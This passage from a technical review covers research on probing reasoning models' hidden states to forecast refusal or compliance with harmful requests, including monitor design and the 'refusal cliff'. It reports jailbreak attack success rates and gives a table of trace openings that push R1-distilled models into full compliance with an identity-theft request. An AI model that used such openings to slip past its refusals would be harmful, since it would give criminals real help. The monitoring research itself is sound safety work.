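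Reading the hidden states at sentence ends probably reduces the jumps. In the middle of a phrase, much of the hidden state concerns the next word, which can differ sharply from one token to the next. At a full stop there is no phrase to finish. However, reading mid-phrase can't explain the low AUROCs in the table, since those scores come from the end of the reasoning, where a sentence would normally have ended.

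Results also depend on the model. When probes were trained on the model's own outputs, the last-token AUROC ranged from 0.712 for Gemma-4-31B to 0.934 for Qwen3-14B. Single-token probes did not do especially well on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which appears in both studies. Chan and colleagues' probe had an F1 for safe answers of 58.0 out of 100 on this model, compared with 69.1 on s1.1-7B. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' last-token probe scored 0.833, and maximum pooling raised that to 0.971.

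Pooling may help partly because the pooled probes include the prompt's tokens, which lets them detect the topic. Detecting the topic is much less useful on Chan and colleagues' harmful-only prompts. But it is unlikely to explain all of the benefit, because Guan and colleagues also compared different runs of the same prompt, where the topic cannot help. There, the three pooled probes scored 0.59 to 0.61 and the last-token probe scored 0.48, though these differences are small and come from only 82 prompts.

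The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Chan and colleagues showed that a probe on one well-chosen token can outperform text monitors, but they did not test whether pooling would do better. None of these studies directly compares sentence-end and pooled probes on the same reasoning model with the same labels.

### Linear and nonlinear classifiers

Before fitting their classifier, Chan and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) to shrink each hidden state from thousands of numbers to 50. PCA finds the directions along which the training states vary most, and the classifier uses each state's position along the top 50. This leaves 51 numbers to fit, 50 weights and a bias, which reduces overfitting. But PCA ignores the labels, so it can discard a direction that varies little but predicts unsafe answers well.

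The result is still a linear probe. If the matrix M holds the 50 directions as rows and m is the average training state, then

score = w·M(h − m) + b = (Mᵀw)·h + constant

In effect, PCA restricts the weights on the original hidden state to combinations of those 50 directions.

Chan and colleagues compared this linear probe with a small neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units. They trained both on between 50 and 2,000 examples from s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B and tested them on new prompts. The linear probe did better at every training set size and was already useful with 50 examples. With little data, the network never correctly identified a safe answer, which was the rare class, so its F1 was 0.

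Chan and colleagues attribute the network's weaker results to overfitting, which is plausible given its size. Even with only the 50 principal components as input, the network would have 10,201 parameters, 200 times as many as the linear probe. The training procedure may also have hurt its performance. Training stopped when the F1 score on a held-out tenth of the examples no longer improved, and with 50 examples, that tenth is only five. If 27% of answers are safe, as for s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT, five examples drawn at random have about a one in five chance of including no safe answers. The comparison is strong evidence for starting with a linear probe when there are few labels, but much weaker evidence about networks trained on large datasets.

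Chrabąszcz and colleagues had enough data to train neural networks because they could use labels from public datasets. In each chosen layer, a three-layer network converts every token's hidden state into 256 numbers, called a latent vector. The probe takes the maximum of each latent number over all tokens, computes a linear score from these maxima, and combines the layers as described above.

The network's added complexity helps little on familiar data. In the table above, the mean-pooled probe, which uses simpler classifiers, averaged only 0.012 less than the network. Guan and colleagues' linear scoring of tokens also worked well, although they were detecting harm in responses already written. Nobody has shown that forecasting an unsafe answer requires a nonlinear probe.

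### The running maximum

To follow a response as the model writes it, a probe needs a score after every token. Chrabąszcz and colleagues get one by taking the maximum over the tokens so far. If z_i is the latent vector for token i, then

u_t = the largest value of each latent number among z_1, …, z_t

score_t = w·u_t + b

The four scores in the toy example could have come from two-number latent vectors, using weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0. If the second token's vector were (1.1, 0.1), its score would be 2 × 1.1 − 0.1 = 2.1.

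| Token | Latent vector | Single-token score | Running maximum | Running-maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.9) | −0.5 | (0.2, 0.9) | −0.5 |
| 2 | (1.1, 0.1) | 2.1 | (1.1, 0.9) | 1.3 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | (1.1, 0.9) | 1.3 |
| 4 | (0.1, 2.0) | −1.8 | (1.1, 2.0) | 0.2 |

The pooled score is steadier, changing by about 1.0 per token on average instead of 2.2. The third token does not change it because neither of its numbers is a new maximum.

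The pooled score can still fall, as it does at the fourth token. The numbers in the running maximum never go down, but the second number has a negative weight, so the score falls when that number reaches a new high. The second number might, for example, rise when there are signs of an approaching refusal. If the probe kept the highest single-token score, its score would stay at 2.1 from the second token onwards, because a maximum can't fall.

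A running mean can also go up or down, but it reacts less and less as the trace grows. After 1,000 tokens, each new token moves the mean by only about a thousandth of the difference between the token's value and the current mean. The running maximum can jump at any point, but once a latent number has reached a high value, later, lower values have no effect. A model that briefly considered complying could therefore keep an elevated score unless another latent number rises to offset it.

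Chrabąszcz and colleagues prefer the maximum partly because it separates the classes more widely. The median probability was 0.80 for harmful responses and 0.005 for benign ones. They report a separation ratio of 139 for maximum pooling, 33 for mean pooling and 1 for the last token. Wider separation makes it easier to choose a threshold, but it doesn't make the ranking more accurate, and the maximum and the mean ranked responses with nearly equal accuracy.

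### Features of the score's path

Two runs can end with the same score after very different histories. One might rise steadily, while the other peaks early and falls back. Chrabąszcz and colleagues call the sequence of probabilities, one per token, a probe trajectory. They describe it with dozens of features in six groups:

- overall level and spread, such as the mean, maximum, variance and final value
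- trend, such as the slope and the largest fall from a peak
- averages for the first, middle and last third, and the changes between them
- the jump where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins
- persistence and oscillation, such as the longest run above 0.7 and how often the path crosses its own mean
- the position of the peak, and the level during the reasoning relative to the prompt

Passing the running-maximum scores from the toy example through σ gives the path 0.38, 0.79, 0.79, 0.55. Its mean is 0.62 and its maximum is 0.79. The largest fall is 0.24, the longest run above 0.7 is two tokens, and the final value is 70% of the maximum. A ratio near 100% would mean the probability was still near its peak when the reasoning ended.

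A second classifier takes these features and predicts whether the answer will be harmful. It trains on trajectories labelled by what the model actually did, even when the probe that supplies its features learned from template labels. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees. Random forest, one of the tree-based methods, always did best.

The most useful features for forecasting harmful answers described where the path ended, including its final value and the ratio of that value to the maximum. Two of the six feature groups were enough to reach the best performance. Forecasts of wrong answers to math problems relied on different features, mostly measures of how erratic the path was, and kept improving as more groups were added.

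The final value is also the ordinary probe's output, so for harmful answers the second classifier starts from the same number and adjusts it using the rest of the path. This helps most when the probe is weak, as it often is on unfamiliar data. The gain does not seem to depend on the particular features chosen, because a small convolutional network that learned its own features from the path did about as well or slightly worse.

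## How early the final answer can be forecast

Lead time is how much the model still has to write when a probe makes its forecast. Researchers measure it in sentences, in tokens or as a share of the trace. An operator who wants to stop a run would care more about lead time in seconds, but none of the studies described here reports it.

Suppose a probe makes a forecast after sentence 40 of a 240-sentence trace, about the average length for s1.1-7B with a 4,000-token budget. The forecast is based on the first 17% of the trace. Chan and colleagues call the 40 sentences already generated the prior and the 200 still to come the foresight. A sentence averages about 17 tokens, so at an assumed 50 tokens per second, the model would need a little over a minute to finish its reasoning.

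Measuring position as a share of the trace makes it easier to compare traces of different lengths. Ri et al. and Chrabąszcz et al. mainly use shares, while Chan et al. report both shares and sentence counts. During a run, however, an operator can calculate the share only if the model has a fixed thinking budget, because otherwise the trace's final length is unknown.

### Accuracy as the trace grows

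Chan and colleagues tested two kinds of probe on s1.1-7B's answers to StrongREJECT prompts. They trained the first kind separately for each combination of prior (how many sentences of reasoning the model has written) and foresight (how many sentences later the answer comes). For example, one probe might use the hidden state after sentence 40 to predict the answer 50 sentences later. A typical trace runs well past sentence 90, so that answer is presumably the one the model gives when the researchers cut its reasoning there. The second kind came from their main experiment, where they had trained probes to predict the answer that comes right after the reasoning. They applied these probes unchanged to earlier points in the trace.

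| Reasoning available | Answer to forecast | Probe | F1 for safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 sentences | Distant | Purpose-built | 35–40 |
| 30 to 40 sentences | 50 sentences ahead | Purpose-built | 50–60 |
| None | End of the trace | Carried over | About 50 |
| All | End of the trace | Carried over | 75–80 |

The lower scores are weaker than they look. In the 500-token data, 27% of s1.1-7B's answers were safe, so a monitor that called every answer safe would have 27% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 42.5. If the share of safe answers is similar at 4,000 tokens, the purpose-built probes did worse than this trivial monitor after 0 to 5 sentences of reasoning, and the carried-over probes did only modestly better before any reasoning.

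The F1 of the carried-over probes rose almost linearly through the trace, by about 3 points for every tenth. F1 at a given fraction of the trace was the same for budgets of 500 and 4,000 tokens, even though the halfway point is around sentence 16 with the smaller budget and sentence 120 with the larger. Forecasts with the same F1 therefore came many more sentences before the final answer in longer traces. Chan and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs about half of the trace to forecast reliably.

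Forecasts for the larger s1.1 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also improved steadily with more of the reasoning. For the R1-distilled models, they stopped improving after a point. Chan and colleagues suggest that the data used to train these models on reasoning explains the difference.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues, who used features of the probe's path, also found that the AUROC for harmful answers, averaged over seven models, kept rising gradually as more of the trace became available. On average, the paths of runs with safe and harmful answers began to separate at the boundary between the prompt and the reasoning, and the estimated probability of harm dropped in the runs that would end safely. Forecasts of wrong answers to maths problems needed less of the trace, and came close to their best AUROC after only 5% of it.

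### Why the carried-over probes did better

The carried-over probes predicted the model's later stance better than the probes trained to predict it. Chan and colleagues call this surprising and infer that the model's stance is largely settled early, so a probe that detects the current stance also predicts the later one.

That explains why the carried-over probes work, but not why they work better. If the stance never changed, both kinds of probe would learn from the same labels and should perform about equally well.

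One likely reason for the difference is the amount of training data. A purpose-built probe gets at most one example per trace, which leaves fewer than 313 after the researchers set aside prompts for testing. The carried-over probes had far more examples because they could learn from cuts at every sentence. However, many of these examples were near-duplicates, and a linear probe doesn't need many examples.

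Cleaner labels may matter more. Suppose that in one run in five, the model changes its stance between sentences 40 and 90, and the change can't be predicted from the hidden state at sentence 40. The best forecast at sentence 40 is then the model's current stance. A fifth of the purpose-built probe's training labels would not match that stance, while the carried-over probe's labels would match it, so the carried-over probe would usually detect it better. Chan and colleagues did not test either explanation.

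In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied four reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusal. They cut each response after every sentence, had the model finish it ten times from each cut, and labelled the cut with the share of completions that showed the behaviour. Linear probes trained on the hidden states at sentence ends predicted the more likely outcome with 64 to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and behaviour, and did best on refusal. Probes trained only on hidden states from the final answer were much less accurate early in the reasoning. The gap between the two kinds of probe narrowed towards the last third of the trace and was roughly zero in the answer.

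This doesn't contradict the result for s1.1-7B. Chan and colleagues trained their carried-over probes on hidden states from the reasoning, before the answer existed. A probe trained on the answer can succeed by detecting a refusal or harmful instructions already in the text, and neither is present early in the reasoning.

The 91% should be compared with the accuracy of always forecasting refusal. On the refusal prompts, gpt-oss-20b complied only about 16% of the time, so that forecast would be right for most of the model's runs.

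### A forecast from the first token

Ri and colleagues used the first token of the reasoning trace to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They standardised the values in that token's last-layer hidden state, reduced them to 100 principal components and fitted a logistic regression to these components.

Within the harmful and benign pools, the AUROC ranged from 0.840 to 0.948 across four models, and the balanced accuracy ranged from 76.3% to 87.8%. A similar classifier, trained only on the identity of the first token, served as a control. The table gives the AUROC on the two pools combined.

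| Model | Hidden state | First token's text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

The control shows that the first token of the reasoning, on its own, predicts almost nothing about the answer, which makes it more likely that the probe depends on the prompt. The hidden state at this position depends only on the prompt and the first token, so nearly everything useful to the probe must come from the prompt or from how the first token combines with it.

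Differences between the prompt collections can't fully explain the probe's performance. The harmful pool combines 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak with 500 from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about national security and public safety. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 23% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 45% of the FORTRESS ones, so a classifier given only the collection would have an AUROC of about 0.59 on the harmful pool, far below the probe's. The probe must be using finer differences between prompts, which could lie in the wording itself or in how this particular model reacts to it. A text classifier trained on the prompts with the same labels would help distinguish these two possibilities.

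Early forecasts also work outside safety. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses yes-or-no questions and reads the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model has written anything. It subtracts the average state for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers, then scores new questions by how closely their states align with the difference. Ri and colleagues, reviewing such work, note that the answer is often readable early for easy questions but much less so for hard ones. Similarly, they note that an early forecast in safety is not in itself a fault in the model, since some requests are so clear that they need little deliberation.

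### The dip in the middle of the trace

Ri and colleagues also measured how well the hidden states separate the two outcomes at 100 evenly spaced positions, from the first token of the trace to the last. At each position t, they averaged the hidden states of the runs that ended in refusal, giving μ_R(t), and of those that ended in compliance, giving μ_C(t). They then calculated a version of the Fisher discriminant ratio:

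J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / tr Σ_W(t)

The numerator is the squared distance between the two averages. The denominator is the variance within each group, summed over all the numbers in the hidden state. A high ratio means the groups are far apart compared with how spread out they are.

In all four models, the ratio was high at the first token, fell in the middle of the reasoning and rose again at the end. Five more models showed the same pattern, including Qwen3-32B and two distilled from versions of R1.

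It would be natural to conclude that forecasts get worse in the middle of the trace, but a low ratio doesn't imply a bad probe. Consider a toy hidden state with only two numbers. The first is s + w and the second is w, where s carries information about the outcome and w depends only on the current word. Let s average 1 in refusals and −1 in compliances, with a variance of 0.5 in each group, and let w be unrelated to the outcome, with variance v. If the groups are equally large and each number has been rescaled to unit variance, as Ri and colleagues did, the ratio works out as

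J = 1 / (1 + v)

If the traces open with similar words, v might be 1, and J would be 0.5. In the middle, where one trace may have a comma and another the name of a chemical, v might be 9, and J would be 0.1. But a linear probe can subtract the second number from the first, leaving only s. If s is normally distributed in each group, the probe's AUROC is 0.98 in both cases.

Varied wording could therefore produce a valley even if no information about the outcome is lost. The results from Chan and colleagues fit this explanation, because their probes read one token at a time and still improved steadily through the middle of the trace. But those probes read only the ends of sentences, where wording probably interferes less. The rise found by Chrabąszcz and colleagues is weaker evidence, because their pooled probes keep information from earlier tokens.

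A similar change occurs inside the prompt. Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions from the start of the user's request to the end of the input. The signal was weak over most of the request and jumped near the end, in every model and in both pools. AUROC and balanced accuracy jumped along with the Fisher ratio, so the change isn't specific to that ratio. The early signal is weak partly because an early token's hidden state contains nothing about the rest of the request. But this can't fully explain the jump, because a token four fifths of the way through comes after most of the request. Ri and colleagues interpret the jump as the model consolidating its decision just before it starts to reason.

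### How much the forecast owes to the prompt

The two main studies both probe for the final answer by fitting a logistic regression to principal components of the last layer's hidden state. They use different models and prompts. Their scores can't be compared directly, because Chan and colleagues report F1 for safe answers, while Ri and colleagues report AUROC and balanced accuracy for refusal or compliance.

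An F1 score can be converted only roughly into an AUROC. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width, 27% of the answers are safe and the threshold is the best available, an F1 of 50 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70, and an F1 of 75 to 80 corresponds to 0.92 to 0.95. By this estimate, the forecast for s1.1-7B gets nearly half of its final improvement over guessing from the prompt alone and the rest from the reasoning. In the models that Ri and colleagues studied, a forecast from the prompt and one token is about as good as the forecast for s1.1-7B at the end of its trace, or only somewhat worse.

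Several differences could explain the gap. Ri and colleagues had about 30 times as many prompts, which matters a great deal for learning which prompts a model refuses. Their prompts are also more varied, which can make the outcomes easier to tell apart. The choice of model may also matter, because s1.1 was fine-tuned on science and maths reasoning with no further safety training and so may refuse less consistently than the other models. The studies don't show which of these differences matters most.

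Neither study compared runs of the same prompt at the start of the trace. The comparison would be of little use there, because a probe that reads only the prompt must give every run the same forecast, even if one run later refuses and another complies.

The same prompt can lead to a safe answer in one run and an unsafe answer in another, which limits how accurate an early forecast can be. If a model complies with a prompt 70% of the time, a forecast from the prompt alone can be right in at most 70% of runs. If 40% of prompts are like this and each of the other 60% always produces the same outcome, the maximum accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%.

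Mixed outcomes are common. Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and found both outcomes for 23 to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, more than half of the prompts were mixed in all six datasets. A prompt counts as mixed even if only one response in ten differs, so many of these outcomes may still be fairly predictable. But where the responses are evenly split, the outcome can't be forecast accurately before the reasoning begins. Yamaguchi and colleagues regenerated the rest of the trace from successive sentences to find where such runs turn towards refusal or compliance.

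## When the model settles on refusing or complying

A probe can confidently forecast a trace's outcome from its first few sentences if they fix that outcome, but if the last few sentences fix it, an earlier alarm is a guess about reasoning the model has yet to write. The evidence seems to conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps determine whether a model refuses, while Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mostly continues along a path set at the start.

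### Fixing the trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four models 2,446 prompts, of which 1,946 came from five collections of harmful and borderline requests. They added 500 more borderline prompts because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the first set. Each model generated five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace, and the StrongREJECT judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

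They then calculated the standard deviation of the scores both over all 25 answers to a prompt and over the five answers that followed a single trace. Suppose half of the traces always lead to a score of 0 and the other half always lead to 1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 for the prompt and 0 for each trace, so the choice of trace explains all of the variation. The table gives averages over all prompts.

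| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace cuts the standard deviation by about half in the two R1-distilled models, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. Some of this drop would appear even if the trace had no effect, because a sample of five answers often misses a rare outcome that a sample of 25 would include. If a model complied in a tenth of its answers regardless of the trace, the average standard deviation would still fall from about 0.28 to 0.19. This could explain much of the drop for Qwen3-8B but not the one for GPT-OSS-20B.

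Individual prompts give stronger evidence. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B was asked to teach identity theft, its five traces had mean scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the ten answers from each trace all scored the same. If each answer had a 40% chance of complying regardless of the trace, all ten answers from one trace would agree less than 1% of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose this prompt because it showed the pattern, but the pattern would almost never arise by chance in a set of this size.

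In the R1-distilled models, scores still vary somewhat after the reasoning is complete, so no monitor could predict them perfectly from the trace. Some of this variation may come from differences in the quality of the harmful help, which matter less for forecasting only whether an answer is safe.

These figures don't show when the model settled on refusing or complying. A finished trace usually contains the model's conclusion, so the final answer should be expected to match it. If every trace for a prompt ends in refusal, the model may have decided to refuse before it began reasoning, or it may have reached that decision through its reasoning each time.

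### Regenerating from each sentence

To find the turning point, Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method from *Thought Anchors* (2025), which measures how much individual sentences of a model's reasoning affect its answers. They cut a trace after each sentence and had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times from each cut. When the scores of the ten answers from a cut agree, the outcome is fixed by that point.

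*Thought Branches* (2025) uses similar resampling to measure the effect of one sentence. It replaces the sentence with one that has a different meaning, lets the model continue, and compares the answers with the original ones:

importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model complies 90% of the time after a sentence that assumes the user is a security researcher, and 50% of the time after a different sentence. The importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. If the model complied 90% of the time in both cases, the importance would be zero.

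A sentence can have a low value even if its idea was relevant, because reasoning models often reintroduce an idea after it is removed. For example, the assumption about the security researcher might come back three sentences later. *Thought Branches* therefore also counts how many removals it takes to keep an idea out of the trace, and measures the answer when the idea never appears.

Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled 32 prompts for each of two models, choosing only prompts on which different traces led to different outcomes. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation in outcomes fell sharply near the start of the trace, often after just one sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it decreased gradually over the whole trace. R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned to reason by imitating R1's traces, whereas GPT-OSS-20B's training included reinforcement learning and explicit practice in reasoning about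 safety policies. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may produce reasoning that looks like deliberation but does not fully function as deliberation. But the models also differ in size, and two models are too few to isolate the cause.

### What the opening sentence can do

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the first sentence's effect directly. They took opening sentences from R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces, placed each at the start of a new trace, and had the model continue from it 15 times. They repeated the test on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model distilled from the same teacher. The table gives the mean compliance scores for the identity-theft prompt, with the openings shortened.

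| Opening of the trace | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "I came across this really concerning question where someone is asking…" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft…" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft…" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone could commit identity theft…" | 0.87 | 1.00 |
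| "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone…" | 0.18 | 0.58 |

A person would see little difference between the second and third openings, but one leads to nearly full compliance and the other to refusal every time.

The published examples cover 28 openings for six prompts. Eleven mention a user or someone asking, and these score at most 0.11 on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 0.15 on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The other 17, most of which take up the task as the model's own, average 0.66 and 0.82 respectively. Perhaps the model is more likely to judge a request, rather than carry it out, when its trace begins by describing the person asking instead of the problem. Yamaguchi and colleagues do not propose this rule, and it has exceptions. "I'm trying to figure out how to approach this query" mentions nobody asking but scored 0.00 on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The six prompts also came from the set chosen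 because their outcomes vary, so the opening presumably matters much less for a prompt that the model nearly always refuses.

It can therefore help to run a probe at the end of the first sentence rather than at the first token. Nearly all of these traces begin with "Okay" or "Alright", and the wording that distinguishes the runs comes later in the sentence. By the end of the sentence, the hidden state can reflect that wording.

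### Continuation variance

Ri and colleagues used the eight answers they sampled from each cut to measure how firmly a partial trace fixes the answer. They took eight traces per prompt and cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. If q is the share of answers from a cut that are refusals, the continuation variance is the average over traces of

4q(1 − q)

When refusal and compliance are equally likely, q = 0.5 and the value is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. At q = 0.95 it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19, and it is zero when every answer is the same. When estimated from only eight answers, the value averages 0.875 even if the true q is 0.5, because small samples often split unevenly.

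In all four models, the variance was below 0.2 after 20% of the trace, and it fell further at later cuts. An average of 0.19 could mean that each cut leads to its more common outcome about 95% of the time. It could also mean that 78% of cuts are completely settled and the other 22% are equally likely to end in either outcome, in which case an operator would have to identify the unsettled runs before trusting an early forecast.

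Like answer-now labels, continuation variance can miss reversals, because Ri and colleagues forced the model to answer at each cut instead of letting it finish reasoning, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did. If a model always refused when cut off at 20% of its reasoning and always complied at the end, the variance would be zero at both points even though every run had reversed.

Other results from Ri and colleagues show that some outcomes do change. When they varied the length of the reasoning, three of the models tended to comply more often with more reasoning, on both harmful and benign prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more often. If runs reversed in both directions, these net changes understate how many did. They also sampled 32 answers per prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome was the same for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts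 were harmful. Reasoning as a whole therefore changes the usual outcome for a minority of prompts, and the part after the first fifth presumably changes it for even fewer.

### Deliberation after the outcome is fixed

Traces often seem to waver, with the model raising an objection, finding a reason to help, then objecting again. Ri and colleagues tested whether these swings matter. They sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. Three other language models then labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Their agreement was substantial but far from perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64.

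Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one swing between leaning toward refusing and leaning toward complying. Ri and colleagues cut the trace just before and after each swing and generated 100 answers from each cut. They called the outcome locked if at least 95% of the answers generated from the cut before the swing agreed. About 74% of swings happened when the outcome was already locked, and 71% to 92% made no statistically significant difference to the answers.

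| Model | Swings per trace | Swings with a significant effect per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

GPT-OSS-20B wavers least, but its swings are the most likely to affect the answer. About 28% of them had a significant effect, compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B. This fits the gradual settling that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS-20B. In every model, most of the swings that had an effect moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

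### How both findings can be true

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when each prompt is considered separately. In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, 90 might each produce the same outcome on every run. For the other ten, the opening sentence of the trace would determine the outcome, with half the runs ending in refusal and half in compliance.

A forecast from the prompt alone would be right in 95% of runs, since it can be right every time on the 90 prompts and half the time on the other ten. After 20% of the trace, the continuation variance would be zero. Ri and colleagues would correctly find a strong early forecast and an outcome that doesn't change from then on, while Yamaguchi and colleagues would correctly find that the outcome on ten prompts depends entirely on the trace.

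In this example, the average standard deviation with the prompt fixed is 0.05, close to the 0.045 for GPT-OSS-20B. With 42 split prompts instead of ten, the average would be 0.21, as in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and a forecast from the prompt alone would be right in only 79% of runs. The comparison is rough because the models' real scores include partial compliance.

The example does not fit GPT-OSS-20B, where the outcome of some runs remains undecided well after the opening. But Yamaguchi and colleagues found this on prompts selected for their variable outcomes. Such prompts contribute little to an average over thousands, so the average continuation variance can easily be low even when theirs is high. An early forecast's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on borderline prompts, where the outcome is hardest to guess and a monitor could add the most.

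Decisions other than refusal can settle at very different times. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction reversed the choice in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that can choose to abstain from acting and found that its choice became much easier to predict late in the reasoning. A probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning, about the same as the 0.63 for a text-only baseline, then reached 0.976 at the end. By then the hidden state may just reflect a conclusion the model has written down. Early settling is therefore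 not a general property of reasoning, and results on refusal do not establish when a model settles on other unsafe behaviour.

### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) report what appears to be a sudden reversal at the very end of the reasoning, which would be surprising if outcomes usually settle early. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the last layer's hidden state and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They call the probe's output the refusal score.

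In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose gradually to a high plateau, similar to that in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which belong to the fixed text that closes the reasoning. Well-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose at the end. Yin and colleagues call the sharp drop the refusal cliff. They interpret it as a sign that the model recognises the harm and intends to refuse, but that something suppresses this intention just before the answer.

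To find the cause, the researchers examined the attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step. For each head, they set all other heads in its layer to zero, took the head's contribution to the hidden state at the cliff, and applied the probe's weights to it. Most heads had little effect, but a few strongly lowered the refusal score.

Yin and colleagues then set the output of those heads to zero. Before this change, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful answers to 31 to 32% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, a collection of direct harmful requests, and to 19 to 38% of WildJailbreak prompts. Removing 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful prompts that succeeded to below 10%. They stopped at 3% when generating answers because removing more heads risked making the models' output collapse.

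Removing these heads changed the model's behaviour, which is good evidence that they affect whether it refuses. Yin and colleagues list several weaknesses of the method: removing a head can damage unrelated abilities, because the same activations serve many tasks, and a model can partly compensate for a missing head. They also ran these tests on harmful prompts, so the results would look just as successful if the model had started refusing innocent requests too.

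### Does the cliff show a lost intention?

The case for a suppressed intention depends on what the probe measures. Its examples of refusal came from the harmful requests in AdvBench, and its examples of non-refusal were harmless questions and answers from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. The labels for refusal therefore matched the labels for harm exactly, as in Latent Guard's training set. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples from the same mixture, but this does not show that it detects refusal rather than harm.

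The high plateau may therefore mean only that the model is processing a harmful request. This is plausible because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. *HARC* (2026) also treats them as separable, and fine-tunes models to couple them so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

Another problem is that Yin and colleagues trained the probe only on the last token before the answer, then applied it throughout the trace. A direction that tracks refusal at the last token may track something else in the middle of the reasoning. The low score at the end, which correctly predicts compliance, is therefore the most trustworthy, since the earlier high scores come from positions the probe wasn't trained on. A cliff could appear even if the model was never leaning toward refusal, if the score tracks harmfulness during the reasoning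 and the upcoming answer only at the end.

In another experiment, which does not depend on the probe, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. It refused more often, so these models would have refused some requests had they reasoned less. This supports the view that the move towards compliance is real. The cliff was also smaller when there was less reasoning before it. If the last tokens alone caused the reversal, the amount of earlier reasoning should matter little. The shift seems more likely to build up during the reasoning and become detectable with this probe only at the end.

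The opening-sentence results also make a last-moment reversal doubtful, at least on some prompts. Certain openings led R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models Yin and colleagues studied, to comply in nearly every continuation. The outcome of those runs was predictable from the first sentence, however the refusal score changed afterwards.

A better test, which Yin and colleagues did not run, would hold the harm constant. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) extracts a direction by contrasting a refusal with a compliant response to the same harmful prompt, which separates the choice to refuse from the recognition of harm. It uses one fixed refusal text, so the direction may partly reflect that wording, though using the model's own varied refusals would reduce this problem. If a probe trained this way on tokens from the whole trace still showed a high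 plateau and a late drop, the case for a suppressed intention would be much stronger.

They did show that the cliff is useful for choosing training data. They defined a misalignment score as the plateau minus the final score, picked the 700 prompts with the largest gaps from a set of 40,000, and fine-tuned the two R1-distilled models on them. Attack success fell to 3–6%, compared with 1–2.5% after training on the full set. This shows that the selected prompts are good training examples, but not that the model had settled on refusing them. An obviously harmful prompt that the model still answers would have a large gap under either interpretation.

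### Recognising harm and complying anyway

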